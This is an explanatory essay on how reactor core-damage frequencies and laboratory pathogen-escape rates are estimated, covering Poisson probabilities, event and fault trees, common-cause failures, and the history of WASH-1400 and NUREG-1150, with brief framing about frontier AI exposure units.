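# Estimating catastrophe rates per reactor-year and per laboratory-year, and whether frontier AI can have one

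## What a rate per reactor-year or laboratory-year means

Engineers and regulators often describe the risk of a rare disaster as a rate, the average number of accidents per unit of a dangerous activity. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have stated how often accidents will badly damage a reactor's fuel per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. Biosafety analysts have tried to do the same for pathogen escapes per laboratory-year, which is one laboratory of a stated kind working for one year. More recently, people who study frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, have asked whether its risks could be expressed the same way. The reactor figures rest on decades of engineering study and the laboratory figures on much thinner records, but interpreting either correctly requires the same few ideas from probability.

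Risk analysts commonly start from three questions, which Kaplan and Garrick (1981) set out in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a table in which each row gives a scenario, its likelihood and the damage it would do. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the whole table, including a last row for scenarios that nobody has thought of. They reject the common shortcut of multiplying likelihood by damage, because a frequent small accident and a rare catastrophe can give the same product. One death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years have the same average, yet few people would regard them as the same risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, uses the same three questions. The NRC's page on its *Level 3 PRA Project* also asks how confident the analysts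 are in their answers.

### Events and exposure units

A rate per reactor-year is an answer to only the second question, and it means little until its author has defined two things. One is what counts as a single event. In March 2011 a tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at the Fukushima Dai-ichi power station in Japan. An analyst can count that as one accident or as three, and counting three triples its weight in any estimate.

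The exposure unit is the quantity by which the analyst divides the number of events. Reactor-years are fairly easy to count. A hundred reactors running for one year give 100 reactor-years, and so do ten reactors running for ten years. Laboratory-years are harder to count because "a laboratory" can mean a single room or an institute with forty rooms. Converting a rate per laboratory-year into a rate per worker-year also requires knowing how many people work in the laboratories.

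Frontier AI has at least two units of exposure that could be used, the training run and the developer-year. A training run is the computation that sets an AI model's internal parameters, often over months on many thousands of specialised chips. A developer-year is one year of work by one frontier AI developer, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that builds models at or near the limit of current capability. A developer-year may include several training runs, or none that matters.

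### From a rate to a probability

Frequency and probability are easy to confuse. A frequency is an average number of events per unit of exposure, and it can be larger than one. A probability has no unit, lies between zero and one, and refers to a definite claim, such as "at least one accident will happen in the next ten years".

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide by NRC staff (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), gives the example of a plant that loses its outside power supply with a frequency of 0.05 per year. That is one loss every 20 years on average, but the intervals between losses vary. Over 40 years, such a plant would have two losses on average, and roughly one plant in seven would have none.

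The usual bridge between the two quantities is the Poisson formula:

P = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure)

Here P is the probability of at least one event. To derive it, we divide the exposure into many tiny slices, each with the same tiny chance of an event. The chance of getting through all of them without an event is the chance of getting through one, raised to the power of the number of slices. As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−rate × exposure), and subtracting that from 1 gives P.

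The recent plant estimates that Siu and colleagues collected for the United States average about 0.00005 core damage events per reactor-year. For one reactor, this is one event in 20,000 years, which has no practical meaning as a waiting time because no reactor will run that long. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the rates add up to 0.005 per year. Over ten years, that fleet accumulates 1,000 reactor-years and an expected 0.05 events, so the probability of at least one event is 1 − exp(−0.05), or 4.9%. The expected number and the probability are nearly equal while the expected number stays below about 0.1, so people can substitute one for the other in that range without harm. Over 200 years, the same fleet would have one expected event, but the probability of at least one would be 63%.

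The calculation assumes a constant rate. Siu and colleagues point out that the rate changes over long periods, because regulators and operators change plants after accidents and studies. Using assessments from the mid-1990s, they put the frequency for a 100-reactor fleet at roughly 0.01 per year, or about 10% over ten years, twice the later figure. Part of the fall came from better plants and part from better models, so a falling published rate does not by itself prove that reactors became safer. Even if the rate is constant, ten years without an accident do not make one more likely, and a cluster of accidents followed by a long gap is normal.

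The probability of at least one accident also depends on whether accidents are independent. The expected number of damaged cores per year is the sum of the reactors' rates, even if the reactors differ or their accidents have common causes. Suppose every accident damaged three cores at once, as at Fukushima. An expected 0.005 damaged cores per year would then mean only about 0.0017 accidents per year, and the chance of at least one in ten years would drop from 4.9% to 1.7%. That lower probability would not mean less damage on average, because each accident would damage three cores instead of one.

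### From damaged fuel to deaths

The event in the reactor example was core damage. The core holds the reactor's fuel and needs constant cooling. The NRC defines core damage as the core losing its cooling water and heating up until severe fuel damage is likely, in enough of the core to affect public health if the radioactive material got out. This falls well short of what most people picture as a nuclear disaster, because the material may still be inside the reactor vessel. The expected number of such accidents per reactor-year is the core damage frequency.

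Core melt comes after core damage and is worse. According to Siu and colleagues, the first melting at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 began about 40 minutes after the first damage to the fuel, and another 80 minutes passed before large amounts of fuel moved. Operators who restore cooling in that interval can stop the accident.

Molten fuel endangers the public only if it gets past the containment, the steel or concrete structure around the reactor. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl each count as one core damage accident, but Three Mile Island released about 0.55 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131, while Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, released about 1.2 million terabecquerels.

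A large early release is a large release of radioactive material that happens before people nearby can be protected. The large early release frequency is the expected number of such releases per reactor-year. Siu and colleagues treat Chernobyl as the only case so far. The release at Fukushima was also very large, but evacuation began about six hours into the accident, and the first reactor's release came about fifteen hours in.

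Estimating deaths takes a further step, because they depend on the weather, the number of people living nearby and how quickly they leave. Chernobyl caused no early radiation deaths among the public off-site, even though evacuation took more than ten hours to begin. Cancers that appear years later need a separate estimate.

### From an exposure to a pandemic

Laboratories that handle pathogens work at one of four biosafety levels, according to how strictly they must contain the material. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Level 4 is for the most dangerous microbes, such as Ebola virus, which are often fatal and may have no vaccine or treatment. A high-containment laboratory is one at level 3 or 4.

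A laboratory accident can stop at any of several stages. An exposure is actual or possible contact with a pathogen, for instance through a needle injury. A laboratory-acquired infection occurs when a worker catches the pathogen. An escape occurs when it reaches the community, usually through an infected worker who goes home. For a pandemic, the pathogen must also keep passing from person to person and spread across many countries.

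Published counts do not always use the same definitions. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) found reports of 309 infections and 16 escapes. Four of the 16 were "internal" escapes, in which the pathogen left its safety cabinet or other primary container but stayed within the laboratory. Some of the other twelve infected nobody, including a case in which a US military laboratory shipped live anthrax after failing to inactivate it fully. Blacksell and colleagues also acknowledge that infections and escapes are hard to separate, because an infected worker normally leaves the building at the end of the day.

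The rate depends heavily on which event the analyst counts. In April 2004 the virus that causes SARS, a severe respiratory disease, escaped from a research institute in Beijing. Based on Blacksell and colleagues' review, this incident adds 747 to a count of exposures, 11 to a count of infections, one to a count of escapes and nothing to a count of pandemics. An incident can infect many people without causing a pandemic. The largest in the review, at a vaccine plant in the Chinese city of Lanzhou in 2019, led to 10,528 cases of brucellosis, a livestock disease that people rarely pass to each other. The analyst also has to decide whether to include vaccine plants in a rate per laboratory-year.

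A quoted "accident rate" may refer to any of these steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of laboratory has one infection per 100 laboratory-years, that one infection in ten leads to an escape, and that one escape in 100 starts a pandemic. The rate per laboratory-year is then one in 100 for infections, one in 1,000 for escapes and one in 100,000 for pandemics. Comparing the infection rate with a large early release frequency would make laboratories look far more dangerous than reactors, and comparing the pandemic rate with a core damage frequency could do the opposite, because each comparison pairs an early step with a late one. Even matching the steps would not answer the third question, since a reactor accident and a pandemic differ enormously in how many people they can harm.

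### Counting and modelling

The more direct of the two ways to estimate such a rate is to count past events and divide by the exposure, in reactor-years or laboratory-years. This requires a complete list of events, a figure for the exposure, and some reason to think that old and new units, or units in different countries, have similar risks. Laboratory records don't meet the first two requirements. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents, and Blacksell and colleagues found 309 infections but give no count of the laboratories operating.

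The alternative is to model how the accident could happen and calculate its rate from the failures of parts that fail often enough to have their own records. The plant in the earlier example loses outside power 0.05 times a year. If its backup supplies failed to prevent core damage in one of every 1,000 such losses, this sequence would contribute 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, core damage accidents per reactor-year. A real assessment adds up the contributions of thousands of sequences, which analysts lay out in branching diagrams called event trees and fault trees. Modelling can produce a rate for an accident that has never happened, but it omits any sequence the analysts didn't think of, and the rate will be wrong if failures they treated as separate share a cause.

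### Chance variation and ignorance of the true rate

Both methods leave two kinds of uncertainty, which risk analysts call aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. Even if we knew the true rate exactly, we could not say whether an accident would happen next year. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the rate itself, which more evidence can reduce.

The observed average and the underlying rate are easy to confuse when events are rare. With a true rate of 0.00005 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors has a 95% chance of running for ten years without core damage. If the true rate were ten times higher, the chance would still be 61%. A decade without core damage is therefore only weak evidence for the lower rate. Ten accidents in 40,000 reactor-years and one accident in 4,000 give the same average, but the longer record gives a much more precise estimate of the underlying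 rate.

Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for what repeated trials would show, even if the trials are imaginary, and "probability" for a degree of belief. An analyst can then assign a probability to a statement about a frequency, for example by saying she is 90% confident that the rate of core damage is below a certain value. A full answer gives a range of possible rates, with a probability for each.

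Published tables usually reduce that range to its average, which can be far from the middle value. Siu and colleagues work through the example of a plant whose core damage frequency has a 5% chance of being below 1 in a million per reactor-year and a 5% chance of being above 1 in 10,000. They use a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives a middle value of 1 in 100,000. The average is 2.7 in 100,000, because the small chance of a much higher rate pulls it up. According to the same curve, there is about a three-in-four chance that the true rate is below the average.

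## How a reactor risk assessment calculates core damage frequency

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), called probabilistic safety assessment outside the United States, models accidents sequence by sequence. Engineers wanted to do this long before they could. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, describes a 1953 proposal from the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford works, which made plutonium for American weapons. He wanted to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, study each link separately and combine the probabilities. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic answers, because its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both reactors and statistics.

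Fault trees, which Bell Labs developed for the missile programme in 1962, provided a usable way to organise the problem. Ten years later the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead a full assessment. This became the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. According to Wellock (2021), *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, nearly 60 experts worked on the study, and it cost several million dollars.

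### Initiating events and event trees

The calculation begins with initiating events, which disrupt normal operation and require the plant's safeguards to respond. A cooling pipe may break, the outside power supply may fail, or a fire or earthquake may damage equipment. Analysts assign each kind of event a frequency per reactor-year. They then multiply it by the probability of each later step in the accident sequence, so the result is still a frequency per reactor-year.

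The list of initiating events has grown with experience. WASH-1400 included only a cursory analysis of the serious 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and Siu and colleagues trace the detailed fire models of later assessments to lessons from that fire. Analysts at first concentrated on reactors running at full power. In 1990, a French study showed that a reactor at low power or shut down could, under some conditions, have a core damage frequency comparable to that of a reactor at full power.

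The analyst draws an event tree for each initiating event. The event is on the left, and the safeguards that could stop the accident are listed across the top, usually in the order the plant would need them. A line runs from the event and splits at each safeguard into one branch for success and one for failure. Each complete path from left to right is one accident sequence, which ends in either a safe core or core damage.

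A loss of outside power is one example of an initiating event. After a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and many of the pumps that carry the heat away need electricity, so the plant starts its emergency diesel generators. If they all fail, the plant is in a station blackout. Batteries and steam-driven pumps can still keep the core cool for a while, so a simple event tree has two headings after the initiating event: whether any generator works, and whether the crew restores power in time. Only the path with failure at both headings ends in core damage.

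The probability at each branch depends on what has already happened along the path. For example, the chance of restoring power in time must take into account that outside power and every generator have failed. That chance would be lower if a storm had brought down the power lines and flooded the generators than after an ordinary grid fault. If an analyst uses the ordinary figure on both paths, readers won't be able to see the error in the finished diagram.

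### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

The first of those headings needs a probability that all the generators fail together, which may never have happened at the plant. A fault tree breaks this rare failure into more common ones. The analyst starts from the system failure, which NRC's *Top event* defines as one of the headings of the event tree, and works back to its causes and their causes. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough to produce the failure, and with an AND gate if all of them must occur. According to NRC's *Fault tree*, the analyst stops at the components and operator actions that have failure data.

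Suppose a plant has three generators that draw fuel from the same tank. A, B and C stand for faults inside each generator, and F stands for contaminated fuel in the tank. Each generator fails if it has its own fault or if the fuel is bad, and the system fails only if all three generators do. The rules of logic simplify the tree:

(A or F) and (B or F) and (C or F) = F or (A and B and C)

The right-hand side lists the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that would disable the system. This system has two, F alone and the combination of A, B and C. The pair A and F would also disable the system, but it is not minimal because F does so without A.

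The simplification also changes the numerical answer. In an invented example, each internal fault has a probability of 0.05 and bad fuel has a probability of 0.001. The probability that one generator fails is then about 0.051, and cubing it gives 0.00013 for all three. Adding the cut sets gives 0.001 + 0.000125, or about 0.0011, which is more than eight times as high. Cubing gives too low a figure because it treats the single fuel tank as three separate tanks. Adding the cut sets slightly overstates the result because it counts cases in which both occur twice, but the overlap is tiny when the probabilities are small.

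Cut sets also help analysts find mistakes. In a tutorial, the Electric Power Research Institute (2026), the power industry's research body, advises them to confirm that each cut set would cause the failure, and then to look for anything missing, such as a single component that could disable everything or a manual backup to an automatic system. Analysts can also rank failures by importance. A common measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, is roughly the share of the total that comes from cut sets containing a given failure. For the fuel tank it is about 89%, so better generators would achieve little until the plant had a second tank.

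The analyst combines the fault trees along each failed path of the event tree to get the cut sets for core damage. One cut set for the blackout would be "outside power lost, fuel contaminated, power not restored in time". Its frequency is the frequency of losing outside power multiplied by the probabilities of the other two events.

### Where the component figures come from

Analysts use tests and real emergencies to estimate the probability that a standby machine, such as a diesel generator, fails when called on. If the machine must keep running, they also estimate its failure rate per hour and multiply it by the hours it has to run. They add the fraction of time that equipment is out of service for maintenance. They rely on geologists for the frequency of initiating events such as large earthquakes, and partly on expert judgment for the strength of structures under extreme loads.

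One plant's record is usually too short to use alone, and the industry's record may not fit the plant. Analysts combine the two by Bayesian updating. They begin with a prior, a range of possible failure probabilities with a weight for each, based on the industry's experience. They multiply each weight by the chance of seeing the plant's own record if that failure probability were correct, and then rescale the weights so that they add up to one. For a convenient family of priors this comes down to adding counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior carries as much weight as 5 failures in 100 starts, and that the plant's generators have failed once in 60 starts. The updated average is

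(5 + 1) / (100 + 60) = 0.0375

which lies between the industry's 0.05 and the plant's 0.017. The method is most useful when a plant has seen no failures at all. Twenty successful starts would give a raw failure probability of zero, and every cut set containing that generator would vanish from the assessment. Updating gives 5/120, or about 0.042. How much weight the industry's record deserves remains a judgment about how closely the other machines resemble the plant's own.

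The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, argues that risk assessments assume plants always comply with safety requirements and have no design problems, although plants report more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems a year. It also objects to the assumption that the reactor's pressure vessel cannot fail. Some of these criticisms are weaker than they sound, because failure rates taken from operating records already include badly maintained equipment. But the objection holds for design flaws that matter only in a severe accident, because routine tests don't reveal them.

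### Common-cause failure in a station blackout

The blackout sequence is short enough to calculate in full. All the numbers in this example are invented. A plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year. It has three diesel generators, each with a probability of 0.05 of failing when needed, and any one of them can power the cooling pumps. If all three fail, there is a 0.1 chance that power does not return in time. If the generators fail independently, the frequency of core damage from this sequence is

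0.03 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000000375

or about 3.8 in 10 million per reactor-year. Nearly all the reassurance comes from multiplying 0.05 by itself twice. That step is valid only if the failure of one generator makes the failure of the others no more likely.

Real machines of the same type often share a weakness. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because somebody maintained both incorrectly. Generators may share a manufacturing defect or stand in rooms that the same flood can reach. When one shared cause disables several supposedly separate safeguards, the event is called a common-cause failure. If analysts know the cause, as with the fuel tank, they can put it in the fault tree. They need a statistical allowance for the causes they cannot list individually. Rausand and Haugen's *History of Risk Assessment* credits early models for this purpose to work by Fleming in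 1975.

The simplest allowance is the beta-factor model. The analyst splits each machine's failure probability, Q, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every machine in the group, and the rest comes from faults that affect only one machine. For three generators,

P(all three fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

With Q = 0.05 and β = 5%, the shared part is 0.0025 and the independent part is 0.0475 cubed, or about 0.0001. Multiplying their sum, 0.0026, by 0.03 and 0.1 gives about 7.8 core damage accidents per million reactor-years, about 21 times the earlier answer. Each generator is as reliable as before, but the calculation now treats one in 20 failures as shared instead of treating them all as independent.

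The next table repeats the calculation with other values of β and with a fourth generator.

| Share of generator failures with a common cause | Core damage per million reactor-years, three generators | Core damage per million reactor-years, four generators |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.38 | 0.019 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 15.3 | 15.0 |

A fourth generator would cut the frequency by a factor of twenty if failures were independent, but with β at 5% it cuts the frequency by only about 4%. The model somewhat understates the benefit of the fourth generator because it assumes that every shared cause disables the whole group. More detailed models include causes that disable only two or three generators. Even in those models, after the first few identical backups, a plant gains more from a different kind of backup in a different place than from another copy.

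### General Electric's estimates and the Fukushima generators

In 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure of its reactors at one in a million per year. The company reasoned that each of the three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years, and multiplied the three probabilities of 1/100 to get one in a million. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) quotes this reasoning from *A historical overview of probabilistic risk assessment development and its use* (Keller and Modarres, 2005). If 1% of subsystem failures had a cause that disabled all three subsystems, the chance would be about one in 10,000 per year, a hundred times higher.

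General Electric made a related argument to regulators that year. Experts had realised that molten fuel in the new, larger reactors might break through the containment, and the company proposed to rely on emergency cooling with so many duplicate parts that a meltdown would not be credible. According to Wellock, Clifford Beck, a technical adviser on the regulatory side, replied that the company had missed the value of independent defences that differ in nature and purpose. The table's last column shows the same point.

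A few years later the dispute moved to the scram system, which shuts a reactor down quickly by inserting its control rods. General Electric calculated a failure probability of about one in 400 trillion. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff used one in 1,000, and experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the commission's safety advisers, also estimated one in 1,000, and he included shared causes of failure such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A shared defect had already disabled the scram relays at a reactor in West Germany. The gap of eleven orders of magnitude came from how the analysts combined the parts, and was too large for any plausible improvement in relays to close.

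At Fukushima Dai-ichi in 2011, the shared cause came from outside the plant. The site had 13 backup diesel generators, and the tsunami disabled all but one. Raju calculates that if the generators failed independently, each with a generous failure probability of 0.1 per year, the chance of exactly 12 of the 13 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. This figure is Raju's illustration and did not come from the plant's own assessment, but it shows how much assuming independence can understate the risk.

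The assessment should treat a large tsunami as an initiating event, with its own frequency and near-certain generator failure once the water arrives, rather than raise β to account for it. The plant's defences were adequate for a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, but the one that struck was about 15 metres high. If a wave large enough to flood the generators came once in 1,000 years (again an invented number), and half of such floods led to core damage, this sequence alone would contribute 0.0005 per reactor-year. Random diesel engine failures would hardly matter by comparison. The estimate would then depend on the history of earthquakes and tsunamis along that coast, which pump and generator records don't cover.

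The physicist M. V. Ramana, in an article reprinted in The Asia-Pacific Journal's *Nuclear Energy and Risk* (2012), makes the same criticism of an assessment for the EPR, a newer French design. Its analysts estimated that core damage following a total loss of outside power would occur once in 12 million reactor-years. Ramana attributes the low number to the assumption that the other failures occur essentially at random and independently. At Fukushima, the disaster that cut the outside power also wrecked the generators' tanks and replacement fuel, flooded the electrical switchyard and perhaps damaged the inlets for cooling water. Ramana accepts that assessments try to include common causes but argues that they often do it badly, and an external event that removes the normal supply and the backups together is the hardest case.

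### Human actions

The 0.1 in the blackout example depends on people as well as the electrical grid, because somebody has to find the fault, choose a repair and finish it before the core overheats. The core damage frequency is proportional to this number, so it would triple if the true value were 0.3.

Human reliability analysis supplies the probabilities of human error. The analyst first identifies the actions that matter, including mistakes made long before an accident, such as leaving a valve closed after maintenance. The analyst then breaks each action during the accident into steps: noticing the problem, diagnosing it, deciding what to do and doing it. The analyst compares the time these steps need with the time available, starts from a basic error probability and adjusts it for stress, training, the quality of the written procedures and the clarity of the instruments. The resulting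 probability goes into a fault tree or an event tree, just as the probability of a pump failure does.

Human errors also share causes. Suppose the operators have two chances to save the core, and the probability of missing each is 0.01. Independence gives a probability of 0.0001 of missing both. But a crew that has misread the situation once will probably carry the same mistaken picture into the second decision. If the chance of missing the second opportunity after missing the first is 0.5, the probability of missing both is 0.005, fifty times higher. (These numbers are invented too.)

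Three Mile Island shows how this can happen. In Bartel's timeline of the 1979 accident, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape while the control panel indicated that it was closed. The operators also couldn't tell from the ambiguous instruments that the backup pumps had failed. As the pressure fell, the water in the core began to boil, and steam made the main coolant pumps vibrate. The operators deliberately switched those pumps off, which made things worse. An event tree with a branch for "operators fail to start the pumps" does not cover operators who stop pumps that are already running. To include such actions, the analyst has to imagine what a competent crew would do with wrong information, and there are far more possible wrong actions than possible omissions.

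A pump's failure rate is easier to estimate than an operator's. A pump either delivers water or does not, plants test it on a schedule, and its performance in a test is a fair guide to its performance in an emergency. Crews almost never face a real blackout, and in a simulator they know that no reactor is at risk. It is also unclear what counts as a human failure, since operators routinely make small slips and correct them. Counting every slip would give an alarming error rate, but counting only uncorrected slips would require knowing how often crews recover under conditions that almost no crew has met.

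WASH-1400 found that human error was important, but an official review led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had not treated it properly. Sandia National Laboratories and the Electric Power Research Institute then began studies of human reliability. Ramana still judged in 2011 that assessments modelled human actions poorly. Giving each error probability an uncertainty range helps account for doubt about its value, but not for actions missing from the tree.

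### Adding the sequences, and the three levels of assessment

Once every branch has a probability, the analyst multiplies the initiating event's frequency by the branch probabilities along each path that ends in core damage, then adds the results. They can be added because the paths of an event tree are mutually exclusive, and the frequencies of different initiating events add up in the same way as the rates of different reactors. The sum over all initiating events is the plant's core damage frequency, which completes what engineers call a Level 1 assessment.

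A Level 2 assessment covers what happens after core damage. According to the NRC, the analyst models how the reactor's cooling system and containment respond, given the condition the accident has left them in. A blackout, for example, may have disabled both the cooling pumps and equipment that protects the containment. The output is a set of possible releases, each with a frequency, composition, amount and time. The analyst uses these to calculate the large early release frequency. If the containment failed early in one of every ten blackouts in the example, the sequence would contribute about 7.8 large early releases per 10 million reactor-years.

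A Level 3 assessment adds weather, population and evacuation to the analysis to estimate early deaths, later cancers and economic losses. Only a Level 3 assessment answers all three of Kaplan and Garrick's questions for the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that nuclear risk assessments are not really risk assessments because they leave out consequences, which is a fair description of Level 1 studies but not of Level 3 studies.

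### Why the parts can be checked and the total cannot

Suppose 100 plants each test three generators once a month, for a total of 3,600 starts a year. If each start has a 0.05 probability of failure, about 180 will fail, so one year of records is enough to estimate that probability to within about 15%. Generators are also similar enough from plant to plant for analysts to pool their records, which is much harder to justify for whole reactors. Siu and colleagues report that the NRC compared the operating records of selected components with the values in earlier assessments and found them generally consistent. The initiating-event frequencies that experts had supplied for early assessments turned out to be cautious, since they were higher than the later statistics.

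Checking a core damage frequency in the same way takes far longer. A record with no accidents supports an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence only when the exposure is about three times the reciprocal of that limit, by the Poisson formula. A fleet would need 60,000 reactor-years without core damage, or 600 years for 100 reactors, to show that the rate is below 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Wellock describes an informal goal from the scram dispute of one in 10 million for any individual accident scenario. Nobody could ever confirm that from experience, because it would require 30 million accident-free reactor-years.

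The beta factor lies somewhere between the two. Simultaneous failures are rare, so there is little data on them, and if plants test their generators one at a time, a shared weakness may look like a few unrelated faults. Yet in the blackout example the common-cause term accounts for 96% of the probability that all three generators fail, so good data on single generators add precision to the part of the calculation that contributes the other 4%.

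The list of sequences can also be incomplete, even when the component figures are correct. The Lewis review called it "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when constructing event trees and fault trees. Ramana cites a 2007 earthquake at Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, where sinking ground pulled electric cables down and opened a hole in a basement wall, through which some radioactive material reached the sea. A fault tree that includes only component failures would also miss accidents in which no component fails. The Mars Polar Lander spacecraft was lost in 1999 when its software, working as designed, interpreted a brief sensor signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early.

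Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis review, was more favourable. Forty years after WASH-1400, he told an NRC audience that the study had captured all the important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right", as Bartel records. The claim about sequences is hard to reconcile with the study's cursory treatment of fire and its restriction to reactors at full power. His judgement of the frequencies rests largely on comparison with later models, which use much the same method, because there are too few accidents to test the frequencies of individual sequences. For the same reason, Siu and colleagues warn against calling an assessment right because the next accident follows its most likely sequence, or wrong because the accident follows an unlikely one. They recommend comparing the causes in the model with those of the actual accident, which can expose a missing dependence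 even when a single event provides little evidence about the rate.

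## What reactor assessments have found and how uncertain they are

The first official probability for a major reactor accident came from a poll of experts. In 1957, while Congress was deciding how to insure nuclear power, Brookhaven National Laboratory prepared WASH-740, a study of the worst that could happen. WASH-740 calculated that a sudden loss of cooling water, if the emergency cooling and the containment also failed, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission asked experts how likely this was and settled on about one in a million per reactor-year. As Wellock records, the commission also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of the probability. According to Bartel, some experts refused to give a number because any number would suggest that the probability could be calculated.

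In 1964 Congress's nuclear energy committee asked for an update. Reactors had grown larger, so the estimated consequences were worse, and the commission wanted probabilities to set beside them. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, used the short operating record to put the rate of major accidents at no more than one per 500 reactor-years. At that upper limit, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would average two major accidents a year. A second estimate, based on judgment, failure data and system diagrams, was between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. Bartel credits this range to the same contractor, while Wellock treats it as separate work. The highest figure in the range was still 200,000 times lower than the limit from experience, and the record was far too short to narrow the gap. The regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the commission did not publish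 the update.

In May 1973, before he had done much of the fault-tree work, Norman Rasmussen briefed the commissioners and gave them the same one-in-a-million figure for a core melt with serious health effects.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its reception

Rasmussen's team published a draft in August 1974 that put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year. The final version, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), gave about one in 20,000. The team used event trees and fault trees to screen thousands of accident paths at two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. It then combined the possible releases with weather and population data in 140,000 cases. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by 1980, the final estimate meant about one chance in 200 of a core melt each year.

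The Rasmussen team's estimate of one in 20,000 was for a core melt, while the 1957 figure of one in a million was for an accident in which the containment failed and thousands of people died. The newer figure was fifty times higher, and Wellock writes that it ended the older one's influence on regulators. For an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths, however, Rasmussen's team estimated one in 100 million per reactor-year, a hundred times lower than the 1957 guess. The team had concluded that melting was more likely than experts had assumed, and that most melts would do little harm outside the plant.

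Experience could hardly test either conclusion. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which rules out (with 95% confidence) only rates above about one in 67 per reactor-year. The estimate therefore depended almost entirely on the model, yet the team gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of only a factor of five in either direction. The same factor around the core melt figure would give a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. The team allowed a wider range, from a twentieth of the estimate to five times the estimate, for the largest natural and man-made disasters on record, even though those had happened and the reactor accidents had not.

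The team conceded that nobody could prove it had found every important sequence, but thought it was unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the total. It also declined to multiply its figure by the 1,000 reactors that some people expected by 2000, because it thought later reactors would be safer.

Critics attacked the calculations and the executive summary, which compared reactor accidents with air crashes, hurricanes and meteorites. In 1977 Representative Morris Udall, whose House committee held hearings on the study, told the NRC that many people thought the study's presentation was misleading. The NRC set up the Lewis review, which reported in September 1978. The reviewers endorsed fault trees and event trees and wanted regulators to use them more. They also found that Rasmussen's team had understated its uncertainties, used a doubtful model of how weather spreads radioactivity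 and made optimistic assumptions about evacuation.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The commissioners did not reject the whole study, although some newspapers reported that they had and people often describe the decision that way. They still credited the study with important insights but warned against uncritical use of its absolute values. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Wellock, the decision nonetheless had a chilling effect on the agency's staff.

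The accident at Three Mile Island came two months later. It began as a small loss of cooling water and grew worse through operator error, and Rasmussen's team had identified both as large contributors to the risk. Before the study, regulators and designers had concentrated on the sudden rupture of the largest pipes. The commissions investigating the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was calling it important to licensing, inspection and the design of new reactors. The accident was good evidence that the study had found the right weaknesses, but not that its figure of one in 20,000 was correct.

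### Five plants in 1990

The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and appeared in 1990. One of its chapters, NRC's *Perspectives on Frequency of Core Damage*, gives a probability distribution for each plant's core damage frequency. The 5th and 95th percentiles of each distribution differ by a factor of 10 to 100, and the distributions overlap. The analysts could say with fairly high confidence that Grand Gulf in Mississippi had a lower core damage frequency than Sequoyah in Tennessee or Surry, but the difference between Surry and Sequoyah was too small to mean much.

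These ranges leave out earthquakes and fires, which the analysts estimated separately for two of the plants. Partly for that reason, they advised caution about any core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. Grand Gulf's median was about 1 in a million, but its 95th percentile was above 1 in 100,000, and the study had not considered some types of accident. An omission matters more when the estimate is low. Adding a missing accident sequence with a frequency of 5 in a million would raise an estimate of 5 in 100,000 by 10%, but it would multiply an estimate of 1 in a million by six.

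Surry and Peach Bottom appeared in both the 1975 and the 1990 studies, so they show how an estimate can change in 15 years. In 1975 the main danger at Surry was a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe or other part of the cooling circuit leaks. By 1990 it was station blackout, largely because the plant had reduced the danger from leaks. The analysts had raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold, because they now included failures of the seals around the shafts of the main coolant pumps, which the earlier team had not recognised. Core damage from leaks still became much less likely, because the plant had connected the emergency water systems and storage tanks of its two reactors, so that operators could cool one reactor with the other's equipment.

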